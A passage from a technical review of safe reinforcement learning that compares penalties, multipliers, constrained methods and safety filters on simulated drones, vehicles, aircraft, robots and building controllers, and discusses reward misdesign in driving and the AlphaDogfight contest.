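In theory, relying on a filter need not reduce performance. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that the best policy trained and flown with the same perfect filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy. A perfect filter changes a command only if it could take the vehicle out of the largest possible invariant set. Practical filters usually protect a smaller set, so they can block good manoeuvres as well as bad ones. The barrier that allowed 30° per second instead of 141° is an example of a filter that protects a smaller set.

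Some designers want a policy that is safe without the filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, filter commands during training and add a barrier term to the reward. A humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles with no filter running. Cesareo and colleagues switched CALOS off after training and found that the tracking errors hardly changed. They conclude that the policy had learned the limits, but for these flights they report only tracking error and reward, not the number of violations, which would test that conclusion directly.

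## Which methods keep their limits in direct comparisons?

Most of the studies so far test a new method against one or two others. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared fixed penalties, a multiplier, CPO and several enforced limits on the same two simulated tasks. They trained each method from ten seeds and tested every policy on 1,000 flights. Their own enforced limit held on every flight. A heavy fixed penalty was almost as safe, while the two adaptive methods, the multiplier and CPO, were much less safe.

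### A flip under a low ceiling

In the first task, a quadrotor flies a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres in about two seconds, flipping through 360° and so flying inverted for part of the loop. The task limits the drone's height but not its attitude. The drone must stay below 3 metres, but the loop peaks at 3.5 metres, so tracking it perfectly would break the limit.

The team's enforced limit depends on a learned backup policy. In a small set of states around a steady hover, a simple linear controller provably keeps the drone safe within its motor limits. The team first trained the backup policy to reach this set from other states. The policy receives a reward of 0.99^N if it arrives after N steps without crossing the ceiling, and nothing if it crosses. Arriving after 50 steps earns 0.61, and arriving after 100 steps earns 0.37.

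In flight, a layer between the task policy and the motors simulates the next two seconds under the backup. It then changes the task policy's command only as much as needed to keep this escape available. The designer doesn't have to prove that the backup works everywhere, because the layer checks it from the drone's current state.

The table includes three other enforced limits. One uses the same layer with a hand-designed backup. The barrier filter follows CBF-RL, the method used for the stair-climbing humanoid, but keeps the filter on after training. The switching shield switches to a recovery policy whenever the task policy's command would make recovery impossible.

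| Method | Safe flights | Position error | Worst overshoot of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, weight 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| Penalty, weight 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m |
| Lagrangian multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 m | 1.79 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 m | 2.41 m |
| Barrier filter | 100% | 3.71 m | 0 |
| Switching shield | 100% | 1.99 m | 0 |
| Enforced limit, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m | 0 |
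| Enforced limit, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m | 0 |

The multiplier, CPO, the barrier filter and the switching shield all had larger position errors than the 1.5 metres a drone would get by hovering at the centre of the loop. The simulation also has no limit at ground level, so a drone that switched off its motors and fell would count as safe. CPO's error was more than 10 metres, so many of its safe flights probably barely followed the loop.

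Policies trained with the heavy penalty broke the limit on about 10 of their 10,000 flights, by 4 millimetres at most, but the penalty also left them far from flying the prescribed flip. Their attitude error was about 88°, compared with 24° for the enforced limit with the learned backup.

Training was also much less predictable without enforcement. The light penalty, the multiplier and CPO each produced at least one policy with no safe flights, whereas the worst policy trained with the heavy penalty was safe on 99.8 percent of flights.

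### A path wider than the lane

In the second task, a ground vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side of a lane's centre, at a target speed of 5 metres per second. The vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre, so it can't follow the whole path without breaking this limit. It must also keep its heading within ±60° of the lane's direction. This second limit resembles an attitude limit, but it doesn't conflict with the path, which requires a heading of at most about 18°.

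| Method | Safe runs | Sideways error | Worst distance outside the lane limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, weight 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 8.12 m |
| Penalty, weight 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 0 |
| Lagrangian multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 1.03 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 76.94 m |
| Barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 0 |
| Switching shield | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 0.67 m |
| Enforced limit, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 0 |
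| Enforced limit, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 0 |

Driving straight down the middle would give an error of 1.77 metres, so the barrier filter, though always safe, barely followed the path. A vehicle that followed the path exactly wherever it lay inside the lane, and ran along the limit elsewhere, would have an error of about 0.35 metres. The learned backup came closest to this figure among the methods that were always safe.

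Enforcement can fail too. The switching shield had rare violations, which Yun and colleagues attribute to rapid switching between the two policies near the edge of the lane.

### A penalty of 1 against a penalty of 1,000

The light penalty's 1.8 percent is weak evidence about penalties in general, because the weight was too low for the task. The reward deducts 50 × (sideways error/1.8 m)² per step. When the path is at its widest, staying at the lane limit leaves an error of 0.7 metres, a deduction of about 7.6 per step. The penalty for leaving the lane is only 1, so the best policy under this reward breaks the limit, as in the split-S example.

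On this estimate, a weight of about 8 would be enough to make staying in the lane the better choice. The team tested no weights between 1 and 1,000, but one in that range might have kept the vehicle in its lane with better tracking than the heavy penalty achieved.

On the quadrotor, the light penalty was closer to the right size. Flying level with the ceiling at the top of the loop loses 0.5 reward per step through the height error, plus any reward lost because the changed path affects speed and attitude. This may be why about half of the flights with the light penalty were safe.

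The heavy penalty's advantage over the adaptive methods is more surprising, since a multiplier is supposed to find the right weight by itself. But the team gave the multiplier and CPO a budget of zero, which is difficult for both, as explained earlier. The simulator also has no wind or other chance events, and without them a large enough fixed penalty can enforce an absolute limit. The result supports using a heavy fixed penalty for a limit that must never be crossed, but doesn't show that it would beat a multiplier on a nonzero budget such as 5 percent.

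### Switching the layer off

Yun and colleagues also flew the best-tracking quadrotor policy trained with the learned backup without the enforcing layer. Safety fell from 100 percent to 0, and the drone rose an average of 0.49 metres above the ceiling, almost exactly as far as the prescribed loop does. The policy had evidently learned to command the forbidden part of the loop, and the layer had been correcting those commands.

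This is a clearer test of dependence than the one by Cesareo and colleagues because it counts violations. Their test found that policies kept their tracking accuracy with the filter off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, studied the same question with 880 trained policies and several kinds of enforcing layer. They conclude that training with such a layer always risks creating dependence on it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't regard dependence as a problem if the filter stays on in flight, but then the more important the limit is, the more reliable the filter has to be.

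The policy trained with the layer had started from a tracking policy. When the team added the layer to that tracking policy only after training, every flight was safe. Training through the layer was still worthwhile because it cut the position error by a further 45 percent.

### Overrides on a fixed-wing aircraft

*Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) compares enforced limits with safe-learning methods on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. The aircraft must fly past five waypoints while keeping its speed between 15 and 20 metres per second, its pitch at or below 10° and its height above 400 metres. The policy commands the bank angle directly, and the simulator caps it at 30° for every method, so there is no roll limit to violate.

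The override's known safe manoeuvre is to level the wings, hold speed and raise the nose. It accepts a command only if the next state leaves enough margin for that manoeuvre. At 17.5 metres per second in a 10° dive, the manoeuvre needs only about a metre of spare height, so enforcing these limits requires much less lookahead than recovering from inverted flight.

The overrides allowed no unsafe episodes during training, while every other method had at least 10,000. CPO and a version of TRPO (PPO's predecessor) with a multiplier came close to zero violations only near the end of training, and neither learned to fly the course. The study didn't include a fixed penalty, so it doesn't show how one would have compared.

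The team tried three overrides of increasing complexity. The simplest replaces any unsafe command with the safe manoeuvre, however much the two differ. On the aircraft, it earned nearly as much reward as the most complex version and intervened least often, probably because its interventions were disruptive enough that the policy learned to avoid them.

In a second task, a car changes lanes in traffic. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and a crash or leaving the road ended the episode. The safe-learning methods learned to end episodes early to avoid further costs, a familiar fault in cost-based methods. Plain TRPO had fewer unsafe episodes than any of them, because it could earn no more reward after a crash.

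### When the filter has to learn its model

The overrides and the learned backup both use a known model of the vehicle. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) built a barrier filter whose model comes from data. This Koopman model adds calculated quantities to the vehicle's state, chosen so that the expanded state changes almost linearly from one step to the next. That keeps the safety condition simple enough to solve at every step. The filter also adds a margin based on the model's errors in predicting recorded motion.

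The table gives the share of time steps past the limit. All methods use SAC, and the penalty weight is 1 throughout.

| Task | Limit | SAC alone | Penalty | Multiplier | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, balancing | Cart position | 23.0% | 21.8% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Pole on a cart, tracking | Cart position | 35.0% | 18.3% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, hovering | Minimum height | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
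| Quadrotor, tracking | Minimum height | 12.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| HalfCheetah, running | Forward speed | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 82.8% |
| Walker, walking | Forward speed | 77.8% | 13.1% | 3.3% | 37.0% |

The filter worked perfectly on the cart, where the model was accurate, but its advantage on the quadrotor was small. The penalty led to slightly fewer violations than the filter when hovering, and to a higher return when tracking (193 compared with 171).

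On the two running robots the filter failed. Impacts with the ground change their speed abruptly, which the nearly linear model predicts poorly, and the error margin grew from about 0.001 on the other tasks to 0.7 for Walker and 1.8 for HalfCheetah. The filter requires

next margin ≥ 0.1 × present margin + error margin.

The formula implies that no command can satisfy this condition once a robot is far past its speed limit, although Kushwaha and Biron suggest that any command can. At Walker's lowest average margin of −7.8, the next margin would have to be at least −0.08, so the robot would have to lose nearly all its excess speed in one step. Its motors can't do that, and the filter then relaxes the condition.

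With one stricter filter setting, Walker's violations fell to 6.7 percent, but its return fell from 2,607 to about 26 because it barely learned to walk. This is another case where a low violation rate mostly reflects a failure to do the task, though the result comes from a single training run.

### How fair are the comparisons?

Hamilton and colleagues give good reason to be careful with results like these. They reran published comparisons from the original code and found that researchers had sometimes given the safe method easier starting states, tuned only that method, or made the competing methods learn to recover from crashes. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this. They also criticise papers that report only one training run, since the result may be the best of several.

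Yun and colleagues avoid several of these faults. They gave all their methods the same reward, starting states and ten seeds. They tuned the methods less evenly, trying six barrier settings, two weights on the barrier's reward term and two ways of starting training for the barrier filter, but reporting only two penalty weights and one budget. Their own method also used 5 million extra simulated steps to train the quadrotor's backup. The large gap in tracking between the learned backup and the hand-designed one is more convincing, because the rest of the method was the same.

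The other two studies are weaker on this point. Squires and colleagues ran each method five times and tuned the learning rate of the multiplier in their own override from a benchmark's 0.005 to 1,000, but report no similar tuning for the rival methods. Their count of unsafe episodes also includes those during training, which do no harm in a simulator and are weak evidence about the finished controller. Kushwaha and Biron used three seeds and never varied the penalty weight. They also trained their filtered policies with a penalty on unsafe requests, so the filter alone may not account for the results.

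The perfect safety scores depend more on access to a model than on tuning. The layer in Yun and colleagues' study simulates the drone with the same equations as the test, without wind, delay or sensor noise. Using such a model is reasonable, since a designer who trains in a simulator already has one. But the 100 percent score applies to the simulator, and a real aircraft would differ from it. The results from the running robots show how much protection can be lost when the model is poor.

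The starting states were favourable too. Yun and colleagues started each quadrotor flight within 0.1 metres of the same point along each axis, and only from states where the backup could succeed. Squires and colleagues always started the aircraft in the same level flight, 100 metres above its minimum height. Neither study tested flights in which a gust or a fault puts the vehicle in a state its training did not cover. The filter by Cesareo and colleagues kept roll within its limit on the training path, but not when flights began far from the target.

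Both studies also used tasks that reward breaking the limit: a loop above the ceiling, a path outside the lane and waypoints too high to reach at 10° of pitch. These tasks are a demanding test of whether a limit holds, but they exaggerate how much the methods differ in ordinary flying. When Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor only had to hover, even SAC without any safety measure exceeded its limit 0.6 percent of the time.

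None of the three comparisons measures violations of a roll or tilt limit.

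## Where else in learned control does this happen?

A car trained by reinforcement learning is usually rewarded for progress and penalized for collisions, so its designer, like the designer of a flight controller, must decide how much weight to give the penalty relative to the reward. Driving also has statistics on how often people crash, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* to judge the rewards that other researchers had published.

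### The price of a crash

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on learned driving and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for settings the papers left out. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the undiscounted return of three trips: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than staying parked, although most people would rank staying parked between the other two.

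| Task | Finish | Stay parked | Crash halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA, a simulator | 1,003 | 0 | 501 |
| Roundabout | 1,225 | −50 | 602 |
| Town driving with planned manoeuvres | 550 | −3,711 | 175 |
| Crossing a junction | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 |
| Driving through a crowd | −31 | −120 | −2,342 |

The CARLA reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues read it, deducts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. The roundabout reward deducts 10 for a collision, which a car moving at 5 metres per second regains in about 0.2 seconds. Another of the seven rewards comes from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be held to the standards of real roads.

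For the two rewards that rank the trips correctly, the team found the crash rate at which driving and parking tie. This is the break-even calculation from earlier, with parking as the safe alternative. The junction reward deducts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for a successful crossing. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the tie is at

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car could crash every 0.11 km and still score as well as a parked one. The crowd reward has a much larger collision penalty that grows with the square of the speed. Its break-even point is 25 successful trips of 40 metres per crash, or one collision every 1.02 km. (The paper's appendix prints a return of −516 for this crash, but its result follows from the −2,342 in the table.)

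For comparison, the team estimated the collision rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, the age group with the most collisions per kilometre even when sober. Such a driver would travel about 2,000 times as far between collisions as the stricter of the two rewards requires. The CARLA reward would need a collision penalty of about 2 million to require even that standard on 1 km trips.

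These figures show how the rewards rank trips, not how the trained cars drove. All nine rewards score finishing higher than crashing, so a policy has an incentive to avoid a crash when it can do so without giving up other reward, like the racing drones that lose future reward when they hit a gate. The low penalties matter when avoiding a crash takes time, or when conditions are so bad that the car should not set out. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some speeds and trip lengths, but modest errors in these would not eliminate a 2,000-fold gap.

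A heavy penalty early in training can stop a policy from attempting the task, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the policy improves. They propose choosing the full value by pricing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation already puts a value on preventing a death, which was $11.6 million in 2020. All eight teams that described their design process had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

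Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most driving rewards were still sums of separate terms, either unweighted or with weights that were often tuned by hand. Their sample includes work from 2022 and 2023, but also some of the papers that Knox and colleagues had criticised, so it does not cleanly compare rewards from before and after that criticism. Many of the rewards deduct the same amount for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. None strictly enforces a speed limit. The only method they found for checking a driving reward was Knox and colleagues' list of manual tests.

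The review describes two alternatives to weights. A lexicographic method ranks the goals strictly and gives each a threshold, so that a gain in comfort cannot compensate for a failure in safety. One team has used this method to train a simulated car with four goals. The designer still has to tune the thresholds, and no two goals can have equal rank. A rulebook also orders the requirements but needs no thresholds and allows some rules to have equal or undefined priority. Planning software for autonomous cars already uses rulebooks, and Abouelazm and colleagues propose building rewards from them.

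### A missing rule in simulated air combat

In August 2020, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between software agents flying simulated F-16s. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the winner, built by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, attributes Heron's success largely to accurate head-on gun attacks.

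According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, the agent flew straight at its opponent while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on. The distance prevents accidents, and in real combat it keeps pilots from flying into the wreckage of an aircraft they just destroyed.

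The contest's scoring did not include this rule. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that an agent damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone ahead of the nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

(3,000 − d)/2,500.

An aircraft lost when its health reached zero, either from gunfire or from descending below 1,000 feet. An agent did no damage when it was closer than 500 feet to its opponent, but Pope and colleagues list no penalty for a near miss and no rule that a collision ends the fight.

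Under the formula, an agent can score much more damage by turning late. If two aircraft approach head-on at a constant speed, 64 percent of the possible damage comes between 1,500 and 500 feet. If each flies at 800 feet per second, an agent that keeps its aim until 500 feet has 0.3 seconds left before a collision. At that speed, an aircraft turning at 9 g would have to break off at about 3,000 feet, where the scoring zone begins, to pass at least 500 feet from an opponent that holds its course. On these assumptions, the training rule would have ruled out head-on attacks.

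Heron could have added a separation term to its own training reward, but its engineer's description does not suggest that it did. Ben Bell, a senior machine-learning engineer at Heron, said in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that the agent gave equal emphasis to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk. It would accept a head-on approach with a 51 percent chance of a kill. This fits the break-even formula, which puts the threshold at 50 percent when a win and a loss count equally.

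Bell added that Heron could give the agent's own safety more weight in the reward. If a loss counted nine times as much as a win, the threshold would rise to 90 percent. But this weighting would not enforce a 500-foot rule unless the reward also counted a close pass as a loss.

The runner-up agent, from Lockheed Martin, did have a penalty for getting too close. Pope and colleagues describe three separately trained policies and a fourth that switched between them ten times a second. To discourage overshooting, the policy for chasing an opponent from behind received a penalty of up to 2 per step for coming closer than about 800 feet. The printed formula increases the penalty with distance, which contradicts the text and looks like a misprint. In a head-on approach, another factor in the formula cuts this penalty to about 0.0002.

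The two policies trained to shoot had no such penalty, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The switching policy's reward had none either. The designers added a minimum distance to the reward to improve pursuit, but it had almost no effect in the situation where the training rule matters most.

Later tests used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, against a human pilot in another aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the testers began real flights only after the engagements were routinely safe in simulation. They started with defensive flying, gradually gave the aircraft a more offensive role, and included head-to-head engagements. The aircraft often came within 2,000 feet of each other, although this is not a minimum distance. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reports on a flight that Frank Kendall, then Secretary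 of the US Air Force, took in the X-62A. Testing in stages limits risk whatever the agent's reward contains, but it does not teach the agent a rule for keeping its distance from other aircraft.

Some work on simulated combat includes attitude in the reward. Greco (2026) trained agents on a flight task that penalized errors in roll, pitch, height, heading and distance. The roll and pitch penalty encourages level flight but does not set a limit on attitude, whereas leaving the permitted range of heights deducts 500 from the reward.

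### Walking robots and their many penalties

For a walking robot, the usual counterpart of an attitude limit is a rule against falling. Designers often apply a small penalty for leaning and end the episode when the robot tips too far, as in the robot-learning libraries described earlier. This suits walking because a fallen robot cannot continue its task, so ending the episode removes reward it would have lost anyway. A drone that exceeds 60° of roll, however, can often keep flying and finish sooner.

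Rewards for walking robots also tend to accumulate penalties for joint speed, torque, foot contact and other details, each with its own weight. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues replaced many of these penalties with constraints on the probability of an unwanted event or the average of a quantity. A designer could then set limits in physical units, and the team had only one reward coefficient to tune. They trained controllers for several legged robots and tested them in simulation and on hardware.

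*Constraints as Terminations* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) gives each violation a chance of cutting off all future reward. If the chance is 10 percent per step, a robot that violates a limit for ten steps has a 35 percent chance of keeping its future reward. A brief violation therefore reduces expected reward much less than a long one, and the robot can still practise recovering. The method needs only a small change to PPO, and the team used it to train a real four-legged robot to cross obstacles. The spacecraft controller described earlier, which discounts later rewards after each violation, works similarly.

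Both methods still require the designer to make choices. The first needs a threshold for each constraint, and the second needs a termination probability, which again affects the effective penalty for a violation. The main advantage is that the designer no longer has to balance several limits against each other through one set of weights.

*Olympus* (Olsen, Malczyk and Alexis, 2025) describes a four-legged jumping robot for exploring Mars that turns its body in mid-air by swinging its legs. Attitude is the task here rather than the usual limit, because the reward depends on how well the body reaches a commanded orientation and how it rotates. The limit is on the legs, which must not hit each other or the body, and an episode restarts whenever two parts touch. The trained policy also controlled the orientation of the physical robot when it was mounted on a rotating rod or hung from a rope.

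### A comfort limit that PPO did not learn

Heating and cooling a building gives a clearer comparison of methods, because the researchers could measure how much the limit hinders the task. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) used a simulated challenge in which one controller must run many different buildings. The task is to reduce energy costs and carbon emissions, and the limit is a comfortable temperature range in each zone. The challenge combines all three in one score, with weights of 0.2 for energy, 0.2 for carbon and 0.6 for comfort.

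The team first tested a conventional planner, which uses a simple heat model to choose settings that minimize energy and carbon over the next five minutes. One version had to keep the predicted temperatures within the band whenever possible. Others could leave the band but incurred a fixed penalty for each degree outside it. The team compared these versions to estimate the shadow price of comfort, which is the extra energy and carbon needed to avoid one more unit of discomfort. This is the Lagrange multiplier from earlier, measured in the units of the score. It was about 0.15, roughly a quarter of the comfort weight, so the score gives the planner a strong incentive to keep people comfortable.

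The planner behaved almost exactly as it did with the hard limit when the penalty was heavy, but let the temperature drift outside the band to save energy when the penalty was light. No single moderate weight worked everywhere. A weight of 10,000 on the planner's scale matched the hard limit on the 30 training scenarios but scored 3.9 percent worse on 48 new buildings, and 11.6 percent worse in Phoenix. A weight of 3,000 was 7.5 percent worse in training and 379 percent worse on the new buildings. The designer needs a weight above the highest shadow price the controller will face, which varies with the building and climate.

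The team then trained PPO policies to set the airflow and heating in each zone, applying the limit in three ways. The fixed penalty used the challenge's score as the reward. The multiplier raised the comfort weight while average discomfort exceeded a threshold. Projection, a form of safety filter, replaced each command with the nearest one that the heat model predicted would keep the zone in its band.

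The table gives the total loss per step on four held-out scenarios, in thousandths, with the part due to discomfort in brackets. Lower is better.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

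The fixed penalty was about four times the estimated shadow price, but the policy trained with it did not learn to keep the rooms comfortable. After 3 million steps, the policy trained with the multiplier spent almost the same on energy and carbon and caused far less discomfort. It therefore scored much better under the reward that the fixed-penalty policy had been trained to maximise. By the first of the two tests given earlier, the savings on energy and carbon did not outweigh the penalty, because training had missed a better policy.

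Chen and colleagues suspect that the reward did not identify which zone had caused a loss, since every zone received the same reward for the whole building. The multiplier may have helped by making discomfort count for more. It reached 50 in one long run and 61 in the other, which raised the weight on comfort from 0.6 to at least 30. The team did not train a policy with a fixed weight that large, so the experiment does not show whether the weight had to be adjustable or whether a larger fixed weight would have been enough.

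Projection kept discomfort low from the start, as expected of a filter with a good model, but after about 1.3 million steps the projected policy began to use more energy. The team did not find the cause, though one possibility they raise resembles the action aliasing described earlier. The sample is also small, with only two long runs per method.

On the challenge's hidden test buildings, the planner with the hard limit had a loss of 0.012, compared with 0.035 for the best of the three learned policies entered, the one with the multiplier. This is further evidence that the learned policies did worse because of their training, and not because keeping to the limit hurt performance too much.

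The team also recalculated the planner's scores with smaller comfort weights. Once the weight fell below the shadow price, a planner that allowed some discomfort did up to 28 percent better. A hard limit is the wrong choice if the people in the building would accept a slightly cold room for a lower bill.

### Harm thresholds for language models

Chen and colleagues list the harmlessness of a language model's answers among the requirements that raise the same choice between a penalty and a constraint. If training adds a helpfulness score to a weighted safety score, a harmful answer can get a higher total than a safe one by being more helpful. For example, if the harmful answer scores 3 points higher on helpfulness and 1 point lower on safety, it gets the higher total whenever the safety weight is below 3. The designer would have to repeat this comparison for every kind of question.

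Chen and colleagues cite Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) as an example of the constrained approach. It instead learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm from human judgements. Training maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a threshold, and a multiplier adjusts the balance between the two. As with an average budget for time past 60° of roll, individual answers can still be harmful while the average stays within the threshold.

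### Left out, outbid or not learned

The failures in these fields have three causes. The table leaves out the walking robots, whose designers mostly enforced their limits by termination or constraints.

| System | Task reward | Limit | How the limit entered training | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of nine driving rewards | Mostly progress or speed | No collisions | Usually a small penalty | A crash scores higher than parking | Outbid |
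| Heron's dogfight agent | Damage to the opponent and its own survival | 500 feet of separation | Not in the contest's scoring | Passes within 100 feet | Probably left out |
| Lockheed Martin's shooting policies | Aim and damage | A minimum distance | Only in the pursuit policy's reward | Attacks from all sides, including head-on | Left out |
| Building planner with a light penalty | Low energy use and emissions | A comfort band | A penalty below the shadow price | Uncomfortable rooms | Outbid |
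| Building policy with a fixed penalty | Low energy use and emissions | A comfort band | A penalty above the shadow price | Uncomfortable rooms | Not learned |

The two simulator tests in the earlier section cannot identify a missing limit, because they work only if the reward contains one. A designer can check for a missing limit by scoring two recorded runs that differ only in the violation. Under the AlphaDogfight scoring, a pass at 100 feet and a pass at 499 feet score the same if the shooting before them was identical. Retraining or better value estimates would not help, because the scores give the learner no difference to learn from.

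A driving reward fails a similar check when a crash scores higher than staying parked, but there a larger penalty can correct the ranking.
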